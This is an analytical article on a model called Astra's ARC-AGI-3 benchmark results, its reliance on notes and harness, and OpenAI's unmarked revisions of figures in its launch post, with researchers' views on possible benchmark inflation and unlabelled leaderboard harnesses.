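ARC Prize's examples of Astra's notes support this. In the game s5i5, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a set order, and listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. A player who had only found winning moves by chance would have no reason to write a plan like that. The examples come from a few games that ARC Prize selected, so they show what Astra can do but not how often.

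The Standard results show that Astra depends heavily on keeping its earlier work. When it could keep only its visible notes, it scored more than a third below its best. Some of its lead over Sol in that harness may also come from better notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, which helps more when nothing else is kept. Writing good notes is a real skill, but it isn't the same as being better at discovering rules.

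When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It declined to call Astra an AGI because the games are so narrow and closed-ended. TNW quotes co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This seems right, given how broadly the foundation defines AGI.

OpenAI's own launch table gives another reason for caution. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Sol scored 60.9. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. So Astra gained 55 points over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, but only 0.3 points on the broader index. TNW adds that Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests of banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning.

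Astra did much better than Sol on some other benchmarks, scoring 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4%, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1%. Like the games, these benchmarks require a model to act over many steps, so whatever made Astra better at the games probably helps with some other agent work. But the gains are too uneven to show a general ability to learn.

### The changes to OpenAI's launch figures

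OpenAI published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and had it back online by late afternoon with several numbers changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post. OpenAI would not say why it withdrew the post but said the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. The last column below comes from a later version of the post.

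| Figure | First copy | Same evening | 4 September | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure changed too. An embargoed draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, and the published post gave a higher number, which Forlini recorded as 99.99% and which now stands at 99.9%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at high, so OpenAI may just have switched to the better of two genuine results. The post's small print, which defines scores as "the maximum at any effort", would allow that.

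Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. They told Forlini that this takes little time and is good for marketing. They also criticised the model's technical document for giving hardly any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes. He said that the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading all tend to keep changing in the last days before a launch. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected the model people could use.

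Haste explains the pattern of edits at least as well as manipulation does. TNW writes that the changes run mostly one way, but several worked against Astra. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's lead look smaller, and two Anthropic models gained one to two points each on a health benchmark. OpenAI also eventually restored every figure in the table to its original value. On the other hand, the versions most flattering to Astra on mathematics and hallucination were online that first evening, when most people could first open the post. OpenAI also didn't mark the changes, so readers could find them only through archived copies.

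OpenAI's account of the ExploitBench figure also changed. It told Forlini that 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. According to a note in the later version of the post, the 5.5% was an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face. Both could be true, but they point readers towards different numbers. Chen proposes that a company that revises a published score should report what changed in the test, which would have prevented most of this confusion.

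### Later models and the unlabelled column

By 20 November, ARC Prize had listed five more entries above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They include GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Other recent models scored far lower, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00% and Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

The list doesn't give the harness for any of these scores, even though every result is supposed to be labeled under the testing policy. It puts GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column, repeating the invalid comparison from OpenAI's launch table. Coverage of ARC Prize's December results attributes GPT-6.2's 100% to a provider adapter. If the other leading scores also come from that harness, readers can't compare the scores of Sonnet 5.5 or Grok 4.7 with them until they know how ARC Prize tested those two models.

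Standard scores would now be more useful for ranking the strongest models, because scores between 96% and 100% leave almost no room for differences. Standard scores would not show how those models compare with the competition entries, however. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, which is higher than Astra's best Standard score, but Tufa Labs' system played different hidden games, used a harness its builders had designed for the contest, and ran on a single graphics processor.
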